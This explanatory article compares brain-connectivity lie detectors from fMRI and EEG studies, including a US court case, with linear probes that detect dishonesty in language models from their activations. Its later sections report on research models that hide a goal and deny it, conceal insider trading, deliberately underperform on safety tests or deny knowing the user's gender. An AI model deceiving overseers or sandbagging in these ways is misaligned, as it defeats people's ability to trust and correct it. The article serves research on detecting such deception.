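# Lessons from brain connectivity biomarkers for detecting dishonesty inside language models

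## How a hidden state is read from a brain or a language model

A brain connectivity biomarker is a pattern of correlated brain activity that accompanies something a researcher wants to detect, such as lying, a certain disease, or consciousness in a patient who cannot move or speak. For two decades, neuroscientists have used these patterns to train classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Many of these classifiers scored well in the study that introduced them but worse when the scanner, the group of people or the analysis changed.

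AI safety researchers now build similar detectors to tell whether a language model is being dishonest, because the text of its answer may not show this. A black-box detector uses only the text, while a white-box detector also uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the Deception Team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI (2026), argues for white-box detectors. The team reasons that a model that lies strategically, keeping its story consistent and lying only where it expects no one to notice, probably has to represent the truth internally, where a detector could find it. Brain researchers started from much the same expectation about people, and they have had longer to find out how it can fail.

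### What a scanner and an electrode record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the tissue uses. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. Deoxygenated blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the surplus oxygen makes the image of that patch slightly brighter, typically by 0.6–0.8%. This change, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, peaks four to six seconds after the neurons fire and takes 12 to 20 seconds to fade. Head movement, heartbeat and breathing also alter the image. Breathing can shift the signal across the whole brain at once because carbon dioxide widens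 blood vessels.

The image consists of small cubes called voxels, which are 3 to 4 mm wide in ordinary scanners (Meyer-Baese, Watters and Keilholz, 2022, *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*). *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* reports about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a 3 mm voxel would contain more than 400,000 neurons and a 4 mm voxel about a million.

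A voxel's fMRI signal is not a simple sum of its neurons' activity. Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, recorded 157 single neurons in five macaques during scanning. All 32 cells that looked like inhibitory interneurons, which damp the activity of their neighbours, rose and fell with the local fMRI signal. Roughly half of the 125 presumed excitatory cells moved against it. In humans, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, found that the signal can move in the opposite direction to the tissue's oxygen use. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, had warned that better scanners would not solve such problems, because they arise from the brain's own circuits. Excitation and inhibition can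 look alike in the signal. So can task-specific processing and a general change in arousal or attention, which is a problem for lie detection.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses 4 to 256 electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up the summed voltage of many neurons near the brain's surface. EEG tracks events over milliseconds, compared with seconds for fMRI, but locates them only to within 10 to 20 mm. The tissues of the head also spread the voltage, an effect called volume conduction. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence* explains that this makes it hard to locate a connection precisely. Two neighbouring electrodes may appear synchronised because both are picking up the same source.

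### From recordings to edges

Most connectivity studies group voxels into regions and summarise each region as one signal that varies over time, rather than giving a classifier the raw voxels. *Less Is Better*, a study of type 2 diabetes, uses the usual method. It divides the brain into 246 regions, averages the activity within each, and correlates every region with every other. With EEG, electrodes can take the place of regions.

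The correlation is nearly always Pearson's. For two regions recorded at T moments, the analyst rescales each signal to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies the two values at every moment, adds up the products and divides by T − 1:

r = Σ z₁(t) · z₂(t) / (T − 1)

The correlation r between two signals is 1 if they always rise and fall together, −1 if they always move oppositely, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Each correlation is an edge, or connection between two parts, and this kind of dependence is called functional connectivity. A set of n regions has n(n − 1)/2 edges. *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) used 160 regions and so had 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 edges.

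Their experiment also shows how much recording is needed to estimate an edge. Volunteers answered questions about pictures in 24-second blocks, answering truthfully in some blocks and trying to deceive in others. The researchers joined each person's lying blocks into one recording and the truthful blocks into another. They kept two components of each region's signal instead of a plain average, which gave two networks per person and condition. Four lying blocks, at one brain image every two seconds, contain 48 images, and all 12,720 edges are estimated from those 48. An edge therefore describes a stretch of time and can't be used to identify the moment of a particular lie. The volunteers also mixed true and false answers as they pleased within each lying block.

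Two regions can share an edge without being directly connected. If a third region drives both, their signals correlate even though they exchange nothing. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* reports that plain correlation produces many such indirect and confounded edges. Researchers use Pearson's formula largely out of habit. In *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025) compared 239 ways of measuring the relation between two signals.

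### What a language model computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it, as the equation in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) makes plain:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

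The attention output comes from several attention heads, which bring in information from the current token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part processes each token separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the running total, or residual stream, as the only channel through which these components pass information to one another across layers and tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. It then outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

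All the intermediate numbers a language model computes are activations, but a detector usually takes them from the residual stream at one or a few layers. At each layer, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

Researchers can compute edges in a language model too. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used the same method as the brain studies. They treated each of the 768 or 5,120 numbers as a region and the sequence of tokens as time, then correlated every pair. For the larger model, this produces a table of more than 26 million entries. From such tables, a simple linear formula could estimate how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would predict a given text. It accounted for 85% of the variance, against 40% for the same formula applied to activations. Correlations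 between a model's parts therefore carry information, but detectors of dishonesty mostly work from the activations directly. They share the next step, the classifier, with the brain studies.

### The linear probe

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call the linear probe the most studied detector that works on activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant:

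score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. A high score means "lie" and a low score means "honest". Training sets w and b using examples with known labels.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, so that every answer is a point on a plane. If the honest answers in the training examples average (1, 0) and the lies average (2, 3), the simplest probe uses the difference between the averages as its weights, w = (1, 3). Setting b = −6 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. The average lie then scores 1 × 2 + 3 × 3 − 6 = 5, and the average honest answer scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 − 6 = −5. A new answer at (2, 2) scores 2, so the probe flags it as a lie. Logistic regression, the more common method, converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1 (a score of 5 becomes 0.993) and adjusts w and b until the probabilities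 fit the labels as well as possible.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that w points towards lying. Suppose the first activation tracks falsehood, the second tracks negation (the presence of words like "not"), and all the lies in the training examples were denials. The probe sorted those examples perfectly, but it relied mostly on negation. It now gives an honest denial at (1, 3) a score of 4 and wrongly flags it as a lie. It gives a lie phrased without a negation, at (2, 0), a score of −4 and misses it. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that Bürger and colleagues found the same confusion in real models and addressed it by finding separate directions for truth and negation.

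The same formula describes the classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained on brain scans, with edges in place of activations. It was a linear support vector machine, which chooses w and b to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. Both methods represent each example, whether a scanned volunteer or a chatbot's answer, as a list of numbers with a label.

### States, traits and what a subject cannot report

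The brain studies differ most in their labels. Lying is a passing state, so an experimenter can compare the same volunteer when lying and when honest. This comparison removes most of the effect of differences between people's brains.

A disease is a lasting trait, so researchers cannot record the same person with and without it in a single scan. They have to compare patients with other people, and they can mistake any other difference between the two groups for a sign of the disease. Consciousness in unresponsive patients is hard to detect because the usual test is to ask, and these patients cannot reply. A classifier therefore has no certain labels to learn from.

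Dishonesty in a language model is usually a state. The same model answers honestly under one instruction and lies under another, and a researcher can collect thousands of examples of each. Hollinsworth and colleagues narrow the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model makes while believing them to be false. Their definition does not require an intention to deceive, and it excludes misleading statements that are true. In nearly all their training data, the model contradicts a fact that is either common knowledge or in the transcript itself, such as the result of a tool it has just used. The experiments on lying volunteers are the right comparison for this kind of data.

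The comparison fits less well when a lie depends on something that training has left in the model. The same researchers studied two model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a known fault. Both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one had it, so only that one was lying. Whether the denial was a lie depended on a trait of the model, so a detector has to tell one model from another, much as a disease classifier tells one person from another.

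Belief also raises a little of the problem that consciousness does, because a model's account of its own beliefs is a poor label when its honesty is in question. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore infer what a model believes from evidence in the conversation, from its answers once they remove the pressure to lie, or from what they know of its training.

### Scoring a detector

A classifier with thousands of inputs can fit almost any set of examples, even pure noise, so its score on the examples it was trained on means very little. Researchers therefore fit w and b on a training set and measure success on a separate test set. Zheng and colleagues used 80% of their data for training and 20% for testing. When examples are scarce, as in brain studies, researchers usually use cross-validation instead. They hold out a small part of the data, train on the rest, test on the held-out part, and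 repeat until every part has been tested. Jiang and colleagues, with 32 volunteers, ran 64 rounds, each time holding out the examples from one person in one condition.

Sensitivity is the share of lies that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. Both depend on the threshold score above which the detector flags an answer. Lowering the threshold makes it flag more lies but also more honest answers.

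AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the need to choose a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Moustafa and colleagues report 0.13 for a logistic probe on answers in which a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probe's scores did separate lies from honest answers, but the honest answers usually scored higher.

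AUROC, sensitivity and specificity don't account for how common lies are, so a detector that scores well on them can still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 80%, the rounded figures from Jiang and colleagues. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, it would be expected to flag 86 of the lies along with 1,980 honest answers.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
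|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,066 | 7,934 | 10,000 |

Only 86 of the 2,066 alarms, about 4%, are right. In an experiment where half the answers are lies, as is often the case, the same detector's alarms would be right 81% of the time. The detector is no worse in the first case, but there are 99 honest answers for every lie, and it wrongly flags a fifth of the honest answers.

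At this rate of lying, specificity would have to exceed 99.1% for half the alarms to be right. Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. In the hidden-goal experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe reached an AUROC of 0.995, and at its working threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If one denial in a hundred were a lie, about 24% of its alarms would be right. The true rate in everyday use could well be lower, since models rarely deceive unprompted.

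Whether 4% is useless depends on what follows an alarm. Judging a person on that basis would be indefensible, but the detector can still help choose which answers get a second check that takes more work, because it narrows 10,000 answers to about 2,000 and keeps most of the lies.

### What a language model permits and a brain does not

Anyone with a language model's weights, the fixed numbers produced by training, can record every activation exactly. Brain recordings are less exact because scanners add noise, the skull obstructs some measurements, and fMRI uses blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Meyer-Baese and colleagues observe that no method records all the brain's neurons at once. fMRI covers the whole brain but can't resolve single cells, while implanted electrodes resolve single cells in a few spots.

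Researchers can also run a model repeatedly on the same text. With the same weights, the activations are the same each time, apart from rounding, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. Human volunteers, however, remember the first run and get bored. Koc and colleagues point out that long task blocks tire people and reduce their motivation, so the fMRI signal reflects a mixture of the task and declining effort.

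A researcher can change a single word of a language model's input and keep everything else the same. To test for belief, Hollinsworth and colleagues delete the part of the prompt that pushes the model to lie and check whether the answer changes. They also write the model's reply for it. After a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", they insert "Yes." in one run and "No." in another, then take the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels much of what is specific to that conversation. Experimenters can't do this with a human volunteer because they can't control the person's reply or return the brain to its earlier state to try the opposite one.

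None of these three things is possible with a brain, and together they remove several sources of error found in brain research. But they do not reveal what an activation means. FAR.AI's Deception Team acknowledges that a detector can lose information in decoding, that a linear probe finds only what the model represents along a straight direction, and that it may pick up the wrong representation, as the toy probe did with "not". These advantages also require access to the model's weights. An outsider who uses a commercial model through its chat window sees only text and must rely on black-box methods.

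## Connectivity classifiers for lying in people

Jiang and colleagues' classifier, trained on edges, distinguished lie blocks from truthful ones with 82.81% accuracy. That figure depends partly on choices the researchers made after collecting the scans, and many answers labeled "lie" were honest. EEG studies of deception have similar weaknesses, plus one caused by how the head conducts electricity.

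### How Jiang and colleagues reached 82.81%

The researchers recruited 45 volunteers and kept 32, with an average age of 20. They dropped three who moved too much in the scanner, five who made too many mistakes under the simpler instructions, and five who had little confidence that they had deceived anyone. A lie detector in real use could not exclude people for lacking confidence in their lies.

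Each volunteer drew three pictures from a set of ten everyday objects, such as an orange or a pair of shoes. During the scan, pictures appeared one at a time, and the volunteer pressed "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether each was one of the three. The instructions changed from block to block:

- In a true block, volunteers answered honestly.
- In an inverse block, they always gave the opposite of the honest answer.
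- In a lie block, they followed a strategy of their own for deceiving others, mixing true and false answers to avoid detection.

Each block contained six pictures, and each volunteer completed four blocks of each kind, giving 24 answers per condition. Volunteers earned ¥100, plus a ¥50 bonus that depended on performance.

With one network for each of the two signal components, the 32 volunteers yielded 128 networks, half from lie blocks and half from true blocks. The researchers trained and tested the classifier in 64 rounds, each with four steps:

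1. Set aside the two networks from one person in one condition.
2. Rank all the edges in the other 126 networks by Kendall's tau, a number that is large when an edge is consistently stronger in one condition than in the other.
3. Keep the highest-ranked edges and train a linear support vector machine on them.
4. Use it to classify the two networks set aside.

They repeated all 64 rounds with different numbers of edges, and 17 worked best. With 17, the classifier correctly classified 55 of 64 lie networks (85.94%) and 51 of 64 truthful ones (79.69%), or 106 of 128 overall. The chosen edges varied a little between rounds because each round had its own ranking, but 15 edges appeared in at least 52 rounds. Ten of these were stronger in lie blocks and five were weaker. Most of the 15 joined distant regions, and the heaviest weights fell on the cerebellum and on two networks that help people control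 their attention and carry out tasks.

To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times. Classifiers trained on the shuffled labels almost never did as well (P < 0.0001). The brain recordings from lie blocks and true blocks therefore probably differ, but it is much less clear how large the difference is and whether it has anything to do with lying.

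### What the score depends on

The researchers picked 17 because it scored best on the held-out networks, which makes the score optimistic, since the test data helped to choose the setting. They also tried other ways of summarising the same scans, each with its own best number of edges:

| Summary of each region's signal | Edges used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both components, as separate examples | 17 | 82.81% |
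| First component only | 25 | 62.5% |
| Second component only | 36 | 54.69% |
| Both components, joined in one larger network | 19 | 62.5% |

The three alternatives had 64 examples each, so 62.5% means 40 correct answers and 54.69% means 35. Guessing would get about 32. The joined network's result is the most puzzling, because it contains every edge the best version used but scored 20 percentage points lower. Jiang and colleagues suggest that treating the components as separate examples made better use of the information they share. Doing so also doubled the number of training examples, which can help a classifier. But if the scans contained a signal strong enough for 82.81% accuracy, the other three versions would probably have scored higher. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth would require testing new volunteers, which the researchers left for later work.

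The label is a separate problem because 44.37% of the answers in the lie blocks were true, and connectivity edges computed over whole blocks can't separate them from the false ones. The classifier therefore learned to recognise periods when someone was following an instruction to deceive.

One could defend this label because a true answer given to mislead is arguably part of a deception, which is why the researchers designed the task around strategy. But a detector of strategies can't be used to identify which answer was false. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher makes a more basic objection in *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009). She argues that a person told to give a false answer is following instructions, not lying. Her objection applies to much of the field. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues,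 2021) pooled 45 fMRI studies of deception and classed more than half of them, including the study discussed here, as instructed.

Lie blocks were also harder. Volunteers took 0.95 seconds to answer on average, against 0.68 seconds in true blocks. They had to remember their three pictures, keep track of a pattern such as "true, false, true, true, false, false" and work out which button fitted it. The same task done as a memory exercise, with nobody to deceive, would be about as demanding.

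Jiang and colleagues concede that their classifier may be detecting mental effort and time spent on the task. The location of the edges doesn't help to decide whether it is, because the brain uses the same control regions for many demanding tasks. Meier and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that found 13 regions more active in deception than in honesty, ten of which also serve working memory, inhibition or task switching. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, an EEG study, starts from the premise that no known bodily signal is specific to deception, so researchers have to rely on indirect ones.

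### What the inverse blocks could have tested

The experiment included a condition that could have helped separate these explanations. In inverse blocks, volunteers gave more false answers than in lie blocks, but they didn't have to devise a strategy or fool anyone.

| | True blocks | Inverse blocks | Lie blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | about 5% | about 88% | about 56% |
| Average reaction time | 0.68 s | 0.85 s | 0.95 s |
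| Instruction to deceive | no | no | yes |

A classifier that responds to false answers should flag inverse blocks more often than lie blocks. If it responds to effort, it should flag inverse blocks more often than true blocks but less often than lie blocks, matching the order of their reaction times. If it responds to the attempt to deceive, it should flag inverse blocks about as often as true blocks. Either extreme would have been informative, but an intermediate result would have been hard to interpret because a mixture of effort and intent could also produce it.

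The researchers had inverse scans from all 32 volunteers and could have run the trained classifier on them, but they built networks only for the true and lie blocks. They used the inverse condition to make the behavioural point that lying takes more than giving the opposite answer. Lee and colleagues did run a check of this kind in 2024, applying a brain-based lie classifier to a task without deception.

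### Lying at the speed of EEG

Unlike the block design, EEG can follow a single answer. In *Exploring time- and frequency- dependent functional connectivity and brain networks during deception*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2016) recruited 32 students and analysed 30, half "guilty" and half "innocent". Each guilty student stole one of two jewels from a safe, while each innocent student found one jewel and took nothing. Both groups then repeatedly saw pictures of six jewels and responded to each with a button. The guilty students pressed "No" for the jewel they had stolen. The researchers compared these responses with the innocent students' honest responses to a jewel they had never seen.

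The researchers computed wavelet coherence for each of the 66 pairs formed by 12 electrodes. Wavelet coherence measures how closely two signals are synchronized at a given frequency and moment. They kept the pairs whose coherence differed between the groups 250 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared but not beforehand. The best classifier used 17 pairs in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second) and had a sensitivity of 93.80% and a specificity of 94.61%.

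These figures are higher than those from fMRI, but they come from a weaker comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared people with themselves, whereas here the liars and the honest students were different people. If trials from one student appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can succeed by recognising that student's EEG. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and do not mention keeping each student's trials in the same fold. They also chose the 17 pairs using all the trials, including those later used for testing. Their statistical test treated 3,120 trials as independent observations, although they came from only 30 people.

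The groups also differed in what they knew. The guilty students had handled the crucial jewel and the innocent ones had never seen it, so the classifier may have detected recognition rather than lying. This procedure, called the guilty knowledge test, is meant to detect recognition, but an honest witness who had seen the jewel would recognise it too.

Liu, Shen and Ji (2019), in *Functional Connectivity Pattern Analysis Underlying Neural Oscillation Synchronization during Deception*, staged a similar theft with watches and analysed 15 people, again in two groups. They measured ordinary coherence, which for two signals x and y at a given frequency is:

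coherence = |Pxy|² / (Pxx · Pyy)

Pxx and Pyy are the power of each signal at that frequency, and Pxy is their shared, or cross, power. The result ranges from 0 to 1. Between left frontal and parietal electrodes, the deceivers had higher coherence in the slow delta and theta bands and lower coherence in the faster alpha and beta bands. Gao and colleagues had also found stronger theta and weaker alpha coherence in their guilty group, though they left the weaker connections out of their networks. Because the two experiments are so alike, we can learn little from either finding about lies outside a mock theft.

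*An Electroencephalography Network and Connectivity Analysis for Deception in Instructed Lying Tasks* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2015) used a different task and got a different result. Sixteen students lied or told the truth about their own lives, and then again in a mock job interview. For the interview, they had to pose as experienced candidates in oil exploration, a field they knew almost nothing about. They could earn up to $50, but only $25 if an interrogator caught too many of their lies. The interrogator's verdicts were rigged to catch 40–50% of the lies.

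Lying strengthened connections in the upper alpha band, the opposite of the result in the watch experiment. The results may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues analysed only the first two seconds of each question, before it had ended. The students knew from the block's instructions whether they would lie, but they couldn't yet have decided what lie to tell, so the effect reflects getting ready to lie.

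The effect also varied with the subject of the lie. The researchers sorted brain regions into four groups, which makes six possible pairings. When students lied about their own lives, connections strengthened in five of the pairings. In the interview, they strengthened in two, only one of which was among those five. These increases were significant only when the researchers measured each connection relative to the seconds before the question. Wang and colleagues trained no classifier, so their study can't show whether the effect is large enough to detect a lie by one person.

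### One source, several electrodes

Volume conduction, the spread of voltage through the head, can produce a surprisingly strong EEG edge between unrelated brain regions.

Suppose two brain sources, A and B, vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The electrode above A records A + ½B, and the electrode above B records ½A + B. The covariance of the two recordings is 1 × ½ + ½ × 1 = 1, and the variance of each is 1² + (½)² = 1.25. Their correlation is therefore 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A researcher who interpreted this correlation as communication between the sources would wrongly report a strong connection.

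Voltage spreads through the head almost instantly, while signals between brain regions take time. Several measures make use of this by counting only the part of a relation that involves a delay. One of them is imaginary coherence. The analyst describes each signal at a given frequency with a complex number whose angle gives its phase, or position in the cycle. Sxy is the average product of one signal's number and the other's complex conjugate, and Sxx and Syy are the signals' own power:

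imaginary coherence = Im( Sxy / √(Sxx · Syy) )

*Inferring Functional Neural Connectivity with Phase Synchronization Analysis* sets out why this works. If the electrodes record nothing but instant mixtures of independent sources, each source k reaches electrode x with some weight a and electrode y with some weight b, and both weights are ordinary real numbers. The cross term is then a sum of real numbers:

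Sxy = Σ aₖ · bₖ · (power of source k)

The imaginary part of a real number is zero, so the measure is zero however strongly the electrodes correlate. In the example above, 0.8 becomes 0. Two perfectly coherent signals an eighth of a cycle apart would score about 0.71, and they would score 1 if they were a quarter of a cycle apart.

Imaginary coherence also discards any real connection that has no delay. *Electrical Brain Activity and Its Functional Connectivity in the Physical Execution of Modern Jazz Dance* therefore reports both ordinary coherence, which may be too high, and imaginary coherence, which may be too low. The phase-lag index and lagged coherence also discount instant relations. Another approach is to estimate the sources inside the head and compute edges between them, but many arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages on the scalp.

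Wang and colleagues took both precautions, estimating activity in 84 brain areas and then measuring only delayed synchronisation between them. The mock-theft studies used measures that include relations with no delay. In the watch study, Liu and colleagues found that frontal regions had higher coherence with parietal and temporal regions than with occipital ones, and concluded that deception relies more on those links. But the occipital electrodes are the farthest from the frontal ones, so volume conduction alone would produce the same order.

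Gao and colleagues spaced their 12 electrodes widely and argued that volume conduction had hardly affected their results, since the regions they found matched those from fMRI. But the 17 connections could still be an indirect measurement of the P300, a voltage peak that appears across much of the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees a rare and meaningful picture. Lie-detection researchers had already used the P300 for two decades. In the crucial trials, only the guilty group showed it, and it fell within the period that the classifier used. If the activity behind the P300 reaches many electrodes at once, it will raise the coherence between them without any change in how brain regions communicate. A connectivity measure that ignores relations with no time lag would have tested this.

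Many connectivity studies of Huntington's disease also acknowledge volume conduction and then use measures that are bound to reproduce it, according to *Neural Correlates of Huntington's Disease Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)*. Connectivity edges in language models can mislead in a similar way. A single attention head adds to many of the residual stream's numbers at once, so two of those numbers can correlate just because they share that source.

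### High scores from few people

*Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* (Taha, Baykara and Alakuş, 2025) reviews 15 EEG studies from 2017 to 2024, most of which used the P300. The studies report accuracies from 81% to 100%. Seven had only ten participants, and the 100% came from classifiers trained on seven people and tested on three. The only study that relied on connectivity measured how steadily the phases of two signals stayed aligned. It reached 88.05% accuracy with 20 participants.

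The reviewers call these accuracies promising but warn that small samples invite overfitting and let researchers pick the set-up that happens to score best. They also say that EEG can't distinguish deception from anxiety, stress or difficulty in remembering, and conclude that it remains an experimental tool rather than a reliable forensic method. The review's figures need some care, because it reports an accuracy of 81.9% in the text and 96.70% in the table for what looks like the same study.

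One of the highest scores, 99.88%, came from LieWaves, a public set of recordings from 27 people who each completed one honest and one deceptive session. *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* (Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues, 2026) reports another classifier trained on these recordings. Its accuracy was 99.94% when the same people could appear in both the training and test data, but fell to 66.7%, with an AUROC of 0.58, on people who were not in the training data.

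Not all of that drop comes from testing on new people. The researchers also used a different model for each test, and the higher figure is based on short overlapping windows of EEG, while the lower one is based on whole sessions. They still consider the lower figure the better guide to real use, because a lie detector has to work on strangers. Neither classifier used connectivity, but Gao and colleagues' score of 94% would also have to hold up on new people.

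### What happened in court

*United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012) was the first case in which a US appeals court had to decide whether to admit fMRI lie detection. The method used the strength of activity in certain brain regions, not connectivity. Semrau owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. To show that he had acted in good faith, he offered the results of scans by Steven Laken, who headed Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection.

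Laken scanned Semrau twice on the same day, asking about a different set of charges each time. He classed the first scan as "not deceptive" and the second as "deceptive". He suspected fatigue, so he shortened the questions and repeated the second test two weeks later. The result of the repeat test was "not deceptive".

Laken's laboratory studies had reported accuracies of 86% to 97%, but a later one, on a mock act of sabotage, had an accuracy of only 71%. He testified that the method had a "huge false positive problem". In one 2009 study, it correctly identified honest people as honest just 6% of the time. The participants in his studies were aged 18 to 50 and none had faced a real accusation, while Semrau was 63.

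A magistrate judge recommended in 2010 that the trial court exclude the scans. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, he accepted that the method was testable and that peer-reviewed journals had published work on it, but did not find it reliable enough. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud without hearing about the scans.

The appeals court upheld the exclusion on two grounds. Under Rule 702, which requires expert evidence to rest on reliable methods, it objected that nobody had fully examined the technique in real-world settings and that Semrau's test differed from those in the research. Under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose risks outweigh its value, it objected that the prosecution had not known about the test in advance and that the scans could not show whether any single answer was true. Laken had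 conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the important questions and still passed. The same limitation applies equally to Jiang and colleagues' classifier, which produces one result for a whole set of blocks.

*Brain Scans as Evidence* (Shen and Jones, 2011) had summed up the prospects of such evidence as "not yet", and the appeals court took a similar view. The court accepted that a judge might one day admit a better technique, in a passage that the law blog Day on Torts reproduced in *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

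In her chapter in Bizzi and colleagues, Kanwisher doubts that researchers could ever properly test lie detection by brain scan. The test would need people accused of serious crimes, some guilty and some innocent, who believed that the scan could affect their case and still cooperated. The researchers would also have to know, independently of the scan, which of the accused were lying. She also warns that people who don't want to cooperate can defeat these methods.

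## Detectors of dishonesty that read a language model's activations

The usual way to train a deception probe closely resembles the experiments on lying volunteers. Researchers instruct a language model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, then fit a linear classifier to distinguish the two. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of probe, and many later detectors build on it.

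### Training a probe on paired instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow the same procedure, which has five steps:

1. Collect about 200 short statements, some true and some false, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert each statement as the model's reply in two conversations. One opens with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
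3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Rescale each activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction opened the conversation.
5. To score a new answer, average over its tokens, again leaving out the last five.

A statement like the one about the whale becomes true or false only in its last few words. Leaving those words out keeps the probe from learning to recognise false statements and makes it rely on the effect of the instruction.

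The label therefore records which instruction the model was given, as in Jiang and colleagues' lie blocks, where nearly half the answers were true. Natarajan and colleagues think this helps because the probe learns to recognise an intention to deceive, regardless of the subject. But Kanwisher's objection to instructed lying applies even more strongly here. The model neither chooses nor writes the statement, so the probe may be detecting little more than the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

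Still, the probe worked on lies very different from its training examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on a model that concealed insider trading and on one that deliberately did badly on safety tests, and Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 for it. However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and they tried only three layers, none of them early. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) probed six models across their full depth and found that the layer had a much larger effect. Their probes were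 near chance in the early layers, did best about two thirds of the way through and got slightly worse after that. They read only the last token, because averaging over the answer made the probes less accurate.

Boxo and colleagues then removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 times in some larger ones, before accuracy fell to chance. Many different probes can therefore separate the same training examples, and nothing in the training data shows which will work on other kinds of lie.

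Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets. The standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. They also wrote 23 pairs, most of them aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 on lies told under pressure about well-known facts. But they chose each pair by its score on the test data, so 0.797 is an upper bound. Someone monitoring a model in use would have to guess the kind of lie in advance.

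### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest answers written by four models whose weights anyone can download. In some of its seven datasets the prompt instructs the model to lie, and in others the model lies under pressure or to hide something it has done. Two datasets come from model organisms, which are models trained to show a behavior that researchers want to study. One of these has information about the user's gender but denies having it.

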